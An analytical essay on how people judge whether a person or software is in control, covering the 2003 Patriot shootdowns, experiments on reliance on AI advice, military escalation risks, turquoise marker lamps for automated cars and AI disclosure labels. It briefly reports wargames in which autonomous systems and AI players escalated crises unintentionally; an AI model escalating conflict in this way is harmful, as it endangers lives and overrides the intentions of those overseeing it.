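Armed forces hide what they are doing from their opponents, and a mistake can kill people within a minute. The crew of an air-defence system relies on it to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They know which machine they are using, but may trust it too much or too little. An opponent watching an aircraft approach has the separate problem of judging what it will do and why, often without knowing whether a pilot, a remote operator or software is in control.

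### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the rules allowed them to fire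 in self-defence.

The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider picture of who was in the air. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning, so its crew thought they were identifying themselves. The Patriot crew took the missing signal as a sign of an enemy.

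Commanders then tried to add a second check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, describes what followed. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

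According to Hawley, the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He was wrong about a weapon under his own direction, unlike a driver who misjudges whether a person or software is controlling the car in the next lane.

In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it mistook for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt.

Patriot's rate of friendly fire looks very different when measured per flight and per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, so almost one in five was against a friendly aircraft. A crew member who had watched thousands of friendly flights pass safely could easily have overestimated how reliable the system was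 when it fired.

Patriot also performed well in its main role, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that it had stopped eight of the nine it engaged, and probably the ninth.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get authorisation, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. This replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

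The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing more information between air-defence systems and giving Patriot's operators more control. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every IFF failure trigger a cockpit warning and that aircraft check their IFF with a controller after take-off.

Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

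The Army started teaching crews to question the system's output. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen training much, that soldiers still left the job before becoming experts, and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

Distrusting a system can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

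### Testing who follows an AI's advice

Accidents cannot show how common over-reliance is, because investigators rarely study cases where the crew decided correctly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

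In most rounds, participants received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

Horowitz and Kahn expected automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, to be greatest among people who knew a little about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one measure of AI background. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

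A high rate of switching is not necessarily over-reliance. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong even when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Anyone who believed that description had a good reason to switch. Many also needed help, since participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5.

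The drop from 25 to 16 per cent could therefore mean that people who knew more about AI judged its advice better, or only that they were more stubborn. One result suggests better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the others. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

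Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, so their reliance at least followed what they had been told about its reliability. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group.

It is less clear that military training was the cause. The cadets took part in 2025 and the others in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the others. The adjusted estimates account for the difference in task performance but not the difference in year.

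Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure is probably misleading. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

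### Order, mistake or fault

A system's behaviour is harder for an opponent to interpret than for the system's own crew. Suppose a patrol aircraft turns towards a foreign warship. A pilot on board may be following an order or making a mistake. If someone is flying the aircraft from the ground, the radio link may have failed. If software is flying it, the turn may be a programmed response, a new instruction or a fault. The ship's captain sees the same turn in every case, but the right response differs. A radio warning may persuade a pilot to turn away but have no effect on software that cannot interpret it.

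Experience with crewed aircraft can mislead a commander who cannot tell whether a patrol is crewed or autonomous. Suppose that crewed patrols cross a border twice in 1,000 flights, once on orders and once by mistake, while autonomous patrols cross it ten times in 1,000 flights, once on orders and nine times because of faults. If the two types fly equally often, one crossing in six is deliberate. A commander who goes by years of crewed patrols will think the chance is one in two.

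The nine faults might also happen on the same day, because the aircraft share software, whereas nine crewed aircraft crossing a border on one day would almost certainly be acting on orders.

NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with an unintended event such as a software fault, from inadvertent escalation, which starts with a deliberate act that the other side finds more threatening than intended. A patrol programmed to follow foreign ships closely could cause inadvertent escalation while working as designed.

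### How much an opponent can see

Many weapons can operate with or without a human decision. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx close-range naval gun and Harpy-type loitering munitions among those that can select and attack targets without a human under certain conditions. An opponent who sees a Patriot battery therefore cannot tell whether a person or the system will decide to fire. In 2003, even the officer directing Patriot batteries lost track of their mode, so an opponent would have had little chance of knowing it.

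A pilot's presence also reveals less than it used to about how a target was chosen. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used its Maven Smart System to get targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. People still made the decisions, but an opponent who saw a crewed aircraft strike could not tell how much software had influenced them. Customers on Taobao had a similar problem when a human agent sent them replies that an AI had drafted.

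An opponent can often recognise a model of aircraft that has no room for a crew. It is much harder to tell whether a remote pilot or software is flying it, and this may change during the flight.

### When everyone knows nobody was aboard

States seem to respond less forcefully to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft than to the loss of a crewed one. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had 28 people with military experience play a crisis between two invented countries, one of them a US ally. They split into seven teams, each with 30 minutes to plan a response after the other country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a drone, and three learned that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died.

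All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the crewed-aircraft teams was 1 in 35. The teams' discussions show some of the reasons. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and its members joked about the loss. Teams that had lost a crew talked about recovering the bodies and showing that killing Americans had consequences.

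The games alone cannot separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US officers about a similar scenario, and in some versions rescuers saved the pilot. Even then, officers preferred a stronger response than they did for a drone.

According to The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022), in a real case that fits this pattern, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The drone cost about $130 million, but President Trump stressed that "We had nobody in the drone." The US responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. One case cannot show what would have happened if the aircraft had carried a crew, and Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war.

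MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's argument that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can now clash without killing anyone. This depends on both sides knowing that nobody was aboard. All the players in the wargames knew what had been shot down, and so did the US when it lost a Global Hawk, which had a remote crew, in 2019. This evidence does not show how a government would react to the loss of an aircraft whose type it did not know, or to an attack that might have been a software fault.

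### What wargames can establish

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, a US research institute, in which players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. Such a signal works only if the other side can see how much autonomy the systems have or believes what it is told. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unwanted escalation. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

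A wargame can show that a sequence of events is plausible and why players made their choices, but not how likely those events are. Lin-Greenberg points out that players face low stakes and compressed timelines, which may make them more willing to take risks than in a real crisis. His teams also had no live opponent who could misread their response and retaliate. RAND's game did include escalation between opposing sides, but its findings come from a single game, and the designers had to decide how fast and capable the imaginary machines were. Comparing several games that differ in only one respect, as Lin-Greenberg did, gives better evidence of cause than one elaborate game.

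Replacing the human players with AI does not solve this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They concluded that nobody knows the answer to the title's question. Researchers can rerun a game and still be unable to explain why an AI escalated, and a commander who sees one manoeuvre on a radar screen has much less evidence.

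### Incident rules and markings

Current international commitments mostly concern operators. The Political Declaration on military AI, which Kahn and colleagues say almost 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a UN draft text from May 2025 also asks states to reduce this bias. These measures could help a Patriot crew, but they would not help the captain of the warship understand why an aircraft had turned towards the ship.

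In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement required warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks, and set up regular meetings to discuss incidents. A version for autonomous craft could limit how closely they approach foreign forces and give each side a way to ask whether a manoeuvre was deliberate.

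States could go further and mark autonomous craft with lights or a radio signal. Ships already use similar signals. Under international collision rules, a vessel that has lost the ability to manoeuvre shows two red lights at night. Other crews then know not to expect it to give way, even if they don't know what has broken.

The military objection to marking autonomous craft is that a mark reveals capability and invites attack. An opponent could count a country's marked craft, study how they behave and look for weaknesses. Some weaknesses depend on the type of control. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which remotely operated vehicles were easier to exploit than autonomous or crewed ones. In another wargame, reported by Lin-Greenberg, players were more willing to shoot down a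 drone when they expected little retaliation. People may also take advantage of marked cars on the road, though less is at stake.

One reply is that the marks could apply only in peacetime, when the main danger is a misunderstanding and most forces are trying to avoid a fight. A mark could show that software is in control without revealing what the software can do. Marking might well lead to more attacks on machines, but a state may prefer to lose some machines if it also makes a war over a software fault less likely. I think this reply would persuade a navy on routine patrol more than one that expects to be attacked.

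A larger difficulty is that states could use the marks dishonestly. In the border example, only a tenth of crossings by autonomous patrols are deliberate, so a government that wanted to test its neighbour's defences could mark a crewed aircraft as autonomous and blame the crossing on software. It could also leave the mark off a drone so that opponents would hesitate to shoot at it.

Marks can also fail when they are used honestly. Once opponents expect autonomous craft to carry a mark, they will assume that an unmarked craft has a crew. If an autonomous craft's transmitter breaks, they could then mistake a software fault for an ordered action. The Tornado's crew died partly because their IFF had failed without any warning in the cockpit.

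Rules about behaviour avoid some of these problems, because an opponent can see whether an aircraft has kept its distance without knowing who or what is flying it. A channel for asking questions would help after an incident, but autonomous systems on both sides could fire during the several minutes officials might need to get an answer. An incidents agreement would therefore also need to limit what those systems may do before a person has time to ask.

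## Marker lamps on self-driving cars

Regulators in China, the US and the UN system are drafting rules for a turquoise lamp that would let other road users tell a car that is driving itself from an identical one with a person in charge. The lamp would light only while automated driving (Level 3 or above) is on, and would stay off whenever a person is driving or supervising.

In 2011, while Nevada was writing its first rules on automated driving, people debated whether self-driving cars should carry an external signal. Bruce Breslow, the head of the state's motor vehicle department, called it the "Bresbulb", as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, later proposed turquoise marker lamps in a recommended practice called J3134. Turquoise stands out because cars already use white,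 red and amber for other purposes.

California and Nevada let Mercedes-Benz test the lamps between 2023 and 2025 on cars running Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. Germany has since allowed the company to use them in tests nationwide until July 2028, as Interia's *Turkusowe światła obowiązkiem w autach. Mają jedno konkretne zadanie* reports.

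### What a lamp can show

The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports the lamps because automated cars respond badly or not at all to eye contact and hand signals, which people use to settle who goes first at breakdowns, narrow stretches of road and busy junctions. The person in the driver's seat may wave a cyclist through, but the wave has no effect on what the car does. With a lamp, the cyclist would know to ignore the wave.

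ADAC wants lamps that are visible from all sides, in one colour and shape, well away from the indicators and not bright enough to dazzle anyone. The FIA, the international motoring federation, made almost the same request to the UN's lighting experts in *Marker lamps for cars in automated and autonomous driving mode*.

A marker lamp shows only that software is driving, not how well it drives. Waymo's and Lyft's cars behaved differently at stop-sign junctions but would have shown the same turquoise light. Like an "AI" label, a lamp may therefore encourage people to overgeneralise from one company's cars to another's.

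### How China came to ban its blue lights

In 2021, a draft Chinese standard reserved blue lamps for cars with Level 3 systems or above. The final version, GB 5920-2024, left those clauses out, according to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026).

Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports that Li Auto began fitting marker lamps in 2022 and most Chinese brands followed. Few cars in China had Level 3 systems, so the great majority of those with blue lamps offered only driver assistance. Many carmakers also built the lamps into the indicators, so a turn signal could glow blue.

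On 27 July 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology barred the lamps from newly certified passenger cars. The public learned of the ban two days later, when a blogger leaked the notice, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of cars already had the lamps, and Carscoops reported in August that the ministry had not decided what to do about them.

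The legal ground was the lamps' colour, because China's standard for exterior lighting, GB 4785, allows white, red and shades of yellow and amber, but not blue. The ministry did not need to show that the lamps misled anyone or caused crashes, and the same rule would also have prohibited a blue lamp on a car that actually drove itself.

On 29 July, the state-affiliated China Automotive Standardization Research Institute wrote that other drivers were more likely to cut off cars with blue lamps or follow them closely, and that the lamps caused glare at night. Zeng Qinglin, who runs the car brand Yijing, wrote that he thought the lamps were banned because drivers who saw them deliberately cut in, expecting the system to brake, and the sudden braking startled the people supervising it. According to the account of his remarks in Caixin's *滥用辅助驾驶“小蓝灯”存在安全风险 新标准正在制定* (2026), some drivers did this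 to test the system's limits.

As reported in the press, neither statement included a count of cut-ins, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even a count could be misleading, because cars using driver assistance, like the Waymos in the cut-in study, may attract cut-ins simply because they leave more space ahead. A fair test would use the same cars on the same roads and switch the lamps on and off at random.

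Such a test could be small. Suppose other drivers cut in sharply five times per 100 km when the lamp is dark and six times when it is lit. If cut-ins are independent, driving about 9,000 km in each condition would give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A handful of cars could drive that far in a month or two. Germany's trial would be a good opportunity, although Mercedes would need permission to drive with the lamps dark.

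On 20 October 2026, the ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785 for comment, which is still a proposal. According to Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026), the draft allows but does not require a cyan lamp on cars with a Level 3 or higher system, and prohibits it on cars without one. If fitted, the lamp must come on automatically when the Level 3 or higher function starts, stay on while it is active, and go off when the car drops to Level 2 or below. The driver must not be able to switch it by hand.

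### False labels and exploited ones

Before the ban, Smith had warned about turquoise lamps on cars that do not drive themselves. In a Chinese shopping mall, he found several cars from more than one manufacturer that had the lamps but only Level 2 systems. He argued that if such cars show turquoise on the road, nobody can rely on the colour to mean that a car is driving itself. A police officer who sees someone asleep in a car with its lamp lit needs to know whether that person should be watching the road, but the lamp would indicate only "maybe no but also maybe yes".

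A marker lamp that wrongly signals automated driving could be worse for a merging driver than no lamp. The commuter in the earlier example might mistake a car with driver assistance for a familiar robotaxi. A turquoise lamp would make that mistake more likely, and if the car then hit him, he would probably blame automated driving.

Carmakers have little reason to protect the lamp's meaning on their own. A company that puts turquoise lamps on an ordinary car makes the car look advanced, but it also makes the signal less trustworthy for everyone who relies on it, including companies whose cars do drive themselves. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, but with the lamps, regulators can ban the false signal.

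A truthful lamp can also fail by showing drivers which cars will give way to them. This seems to be mainly what happened in the Chinese cut-ins. A lit lamp on a Level 2 car falsely suggested that the car was driving itself, but it correctly showed that a system was on, and that system may well have braked when someone cut in. The drivers Zeng described may have been correct in expecting the car to brake. They could save a few seconds by cutting in, while the people in the car behind them bore the discomfort and some of the risk.

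China's October draft deals with false labels but does nothing about exploitation, and could even increase it. Suppose half of all lit cars brake in time for 99 per cent of cut-ins, and the other half for 85 per cent. A car with a lit lamp then has a 92 per cent chance of braking in time. An impatient driver who cuts in only when that chance is at least 95 per cent stays in his lane. If the law removes lamps from the less reliable cars, the chance for a lit car rises to 99 per cent, and he cuts in.

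Making the lamp less informative would be a poor solution, because cyclists and police would also lose useful information. Penalties for dangerous cut-ins would be better targeted, and automated cars carry cameras that could supply the evidence. The problem would probably be greatest for private cars. People can often recognise a robotaxi by its sensors and livery, so a lamp adds less, whereas a private Mercedes looks like any other until its lamp comes on.

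### The UN and US drafts

FRAV (2022), a UN working group on automated vehicles, initially recommended against requiring an extra lamp everywhere but wanted uniform rules for countries that chose to have one. The carmakers' international organisation, OICA, was concerned about letting each country decide whether to require, allow or forbid the lamps.

In April 2025, Japan presented a survey asking drivers in Japan, the US, the UK and Germany whether the lamps were needed. The chair of the UN's lighting working party then encouraged a task force to write a stand-alone regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025), part of a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Surveys like this can show whether people want a lamp but not whether it would make them safer, because supporters might use it either to give automated cars more room or to cut in front of them.

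At the working party's session that October, France, Japan and the European parts makers' association backed lamps visible from every direction (TF AVSR, 2025). Japan wanted the rule ready by mid-2026, together with the UN's main regulation on automated driving. The UN forum adopted its framework for automated driving in June 2026 (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, 2026), but the lamp rule was still a draft. A TF AVSR status report from that spring listed several unsettled questions, including whether the lamps might conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

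The lighting experts' group GTB drafted much of the technical detail. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (June 2026) proposed brightness limits of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 by night for front lamps, and lower limits for rear lamps. Limits like these would address complaints in China about glare. The lamps would be blue-green and switch on automatically, with no manual control for drivers.

Under the proposal put to the working party, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car built to the regulation must have lamps at the front and rear, while side lamps are optional. Each country decides whether cars may or must use them. GTB's September draft applies to lamps "if fitted" and tentatively confirms that countries may prohibit their use. The lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that ban them. They could therefore turn off when a car drives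 itself across a border, and people on the other side might assume that a person had taken over.

The working party did not adopt the regulation at its session in October 2026. The task force presented a first draft, and Japan urged the others to finish it without delay. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting the UN's road traffic forum. The chair asked the task force to prepare an official document for the next session.

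The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed its own rule the same month. Potter reports that the rule would let carmakers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps that all switch on and off together. Like the Chinese draft, it would not require the lamps.

| | China, October 2026 | US, October 2026 | UN, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Draft for comment | Draft for comment | First draft, not adopted |
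| Must cars have the lamps? | No | No | Each country decides |
| When are the lamps lit? | While a Level 3 or higher function is active | While the system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road | While the system is driving, in countries that require the lamps |
| Colour | Cyan | Cyan | Turquoise, with EC and Dutch reservations |

### The carmakers' objections

In April 2026, carmakers set out their objections in a position paper for the UN lighting group, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* summarises. They argued that nobody had demonstrated a net safety benefit on real roads. They also raised concerns about children's safety and warned that the lamps could help people target automated vehicles for violence or robbery. They said the lamps could give hackers another way in and that people could fake the signal.

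Marker lamps have no demonstrated benefit, which is a serious objection to them. Waymo's cars have a far better injury record than human drivers on surface streets, so an automated car can evidently be safe without a standard lamp. But Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, so their record is weak evidence about private cars that are hard to tell apart from human-driven ones.

The risk of targeting also depends on the vehicle. Vandals can already find robotaxis, but a lit lamp would show a thief watching lorries at night which ones might have nobody on board to resist.

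Anyone with a turquoise bulb could easily fake the signal. Rules about automatic switching bind the carmaker, but they don't stop an owner from adding her own lamp so she can use her phone at the wheel. Smith asks regulators to watch for this in retrofitted cars as well as new ones.

Supporters give reasons besides crash prevention. NTSEL, a Japanese laboratory, argues in a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) that lamps would improve public acceptance, help with traffic management and enforcement, and make it easier for emergency vehicles to get through. Enforcement is the most convincing reason, because it does not require other drivers to behave differently. An officer who sees a driver watching a film needs to know whether the law allows it at that moment.

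An electronic signal that only the police could read would also answer the officer's question, much as the EU's flags on trading orders inform regulators but not other traders. It would be harder to fake than a bulb and would not help anyone who wanted to cut in. But ADAC's cyclist still wouldn't know whether to trust a wave. France, Japan and the parts makers wanted the lamps to serve pedestrians and other road users as well as the police.

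### Showing status and showing intention

A marker lamp shows a car's status by indicating that software is driving. An exterior display can instead show the car's intention, such as to give way. Smith quotes a recommendation from the UN's road traffic forum that systems at Levels 4 and 5 communicate both.

For a pedestrian at the kerb, knowing what the car is about to do is usually more useful than knowing that it is driving itself. She can learn from a turquoise lamp that eye contact is pointless, and it may remind her that such cars usually stop, but she still does not know whether this one has detected her. She can learn that from a message that the car is giving way, provided the message is true.

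A government-funded Korean project tested such messages between 2021 and 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises the results, which the Korean testing institute KATRI presented to the UN task force. Messages projected from the car cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds. When the car signalled that it was yielding, every pedestrian decided to cross. Trust in automated vehicles rose from 24.0 to 41.5 per cent, and the share who thought them safe rose from 21.6 to 37.3 per cent. People preferred cyan text to symbols.

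The 100 per cent figure does not show whether pedestrians were still checking the car. They should cross when a car really is yielding, but they would also have crossed if they had simply obeyed the message. Researchers could test this by having some simulated cars show the message and then fail to stop, and counting how many people notice in time. Likewise, the rise in trust is an improvement only if the cars are reliable enough to justify it.

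A truthful message can also reach the wrong person. A car may yield to a woman on the left while a man on the right reads the same words and steps out. It may also stop for her while a car in the next lane keeps going. Carmakers could reduce the first risk by aiming the projection at one place on the road. They could also make messages more reliable by showing them only after the car has started braking. China's October draft would also set standards for text displays and human-like patterns on cars.

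Intention displays don't have to show whether a person or software is driving. A front lamp that lit when the car braked would help pedestrians in either case, and it wouldn't let impatient drivers pick out in advance the cars likely to brake for them. But it would light too late to help someone choose which car to merge in front of, and it wouldn't help a police officer determine whether the person in the driver's seat is allowed to be asleep.

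## Telling people that a counterpart is an AI

People can learn that a counterpart is an AI from a turquoise lamp on a self-driving car or from the words "I'm an AI assistant" at the start of a call. When people know whether a counterpart is a human or a machine, they can keep separate expectations for each, as players did in Jiang and colleagues' trust game once they could see which candidates were bots.

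People can't tell from an AI label how reliable a particular system is at a particular task. Suppose half of all AI callers run on a system that keeps 95 per cent of its promises, half run on one that keeps 60 per cent, and all of them truthfully say that they are AI. The woman from the valuer example learns that AI callers keep 77.5 per cent of their promises on average, which is below her threshold of 80 per cent, so she turns them all down. She has used the label correctly but still gives up a gain of 0.75 on every call from the better system.

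### One-off games with a labelled partner

Labels can also change how people behave before they have any experience with their counterpart. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money. ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of one player, who still received the winnings. In four of the six versions of the experiment, the other player made two decisions, one to apply if a person was deciding and one to apply if ChatGPT was. Players saw no results between games, so they could not learn how ChatGPT behaved.

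| Decision | Partner is a person | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular answer when both must match | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered to the partner (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

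Some of these reductions were mistakes and others were sensible. In the stag hunt, each player gets 8 if both cooperate, and a player who holds back while the other cooperates gets 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30 per cent who held back under-relied on it and lost 3 units each. But ChatGPT returned little money when people trusted it, and it rarely picked the popular answer in the matching game. Players were right to rely on it less in those games, though they had no evidence for doing so.

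Expectations are only part of the explanation, because players said they cared less about equal shares when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions, even though a person would receive the money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) also found, in two similar games, that people apply different social norms to humans than to language models acting on a person's behalf. People who offer an AI less may therefore not feel that they are breaking a rule.

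The method may have enlarged the differences, because the same people answered for both kinds of partner, and being asked twice suggests that the answers should differ. The experiment also used ChatGPT as it was in January 2023. The penalty was no smaller among players who had used ChatGPT before, which is some reason to doubt that familiarity alone removes it.

In the remaining two versions, players made a single decision without knowing whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. They behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT, and others did so 41 per cent of the time. People who are unsure seem to act as if their counterpart is human.

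### Fifty rounds with the same partner

One-off games give people no chance to correct a bad first guess. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gave people that chance, but they did not correct their guesses. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of them the truth about the partner and lied to the rest, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

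The bot played the game well, rewarding cooperation, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing prolonged defection. People cooperated with bots in 46 per cent of rounds and with other people in 41 per cent. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage.

The penalty was not clear in the first round. By the second, the odds of cooperating were about 60 per cent higher with a supposed human than with a supposed bot, after allowing for the partner's previous move. The gap lasted until the end of the 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made essentially no difference.

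Part of the reason may be that the label also changed the bot's behaviour. The bot adjusted its goals to the payoffs it received. When people who knew it was a bot defected more, it lowered those goals and became less likely to work towards mutual cooperation. People who distrusted the bot at first could therefore end up with more reason to distrust it.

Two differences may explain why experience overcame the initial preference for humans in Jiang and colleagues' game but not in the 2019 experiment. Jiang and colleagues' players chose between humans and bots and could compare the returns, whereas each player in the 2019 experiment had only one partner. Selectors in the trust game also gained nothing by rejecting a generous bot, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperative partner earns the most. A player who feels no guilt towards machines may therefore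 defect because she expects the bot to cooperate, and better information about the bot won't stop this exploitation. It was usually a poor strategy over 50 rounds, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more.

### What people infer from a missing label

If only some AI systems carry labels, people may assume that every unlabelled counterpart is human. Suppose half of all counterparts are AI and 60 per cent of those have a label. Out of 100 counterparts, 50 are human, 30 are labelled AI and 20 are unlabelled AI. The chance that an unlabelled counterpart is AI is then 20 in 70, or 29 per cent, which is lower than the original 50 per cent but still far from zero.

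The error can leave people worse off than having no labels at all. Take the earlier case in which human callers keep 95 per cent of their promises and AI callers keep 70 per cent. Suppose the woman loses nine times as much from a wasted afternoon as she gains from a kept appointment, so she should rely only on callers who keep more than 90 per cent of their promises. Without labels, callers as a whole keep 82.5 per cent, and she should rely on nobody. With 60 per cent of AI callers labelled, the unlabelled callers keep about 88 per cent, which is still too few. If she takes them all for human, she expects 95 per cent and relies on them, losing on average about 0.21 times the gain from a kept appointment on each unlabelled call. Labels start to help her only when more than 75 per cent of AI callers carry one.

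These figures assume that labelled and unlabelled AI callers are equally reliable. Firms that skip the label may well be careless in other ways. If their systems kept only 40 per cent of their promises, unlabelled callers as a group would keep about 79 per cent, below even her original threshold of 0.80. A missing label also becomes weaker evidence that a caller is human as AI callers become more common. If 90 per cent of callers were AI and 60 per cent of those AI callers had labels, 78 per cent of unlabelled callers would be AI.

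The best-known evidence that people misread missing labels comes from research on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. A second group, who saw warnings on some false headlines, would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2 per cent of those without one. A third group also saw a "true" mark on some true headlines, and would consider sharing 26.9 per cent of the unmarked false ones. Once people could see that checkers also marked true stories, they no longer took a missing label as a sign that a headline was true.

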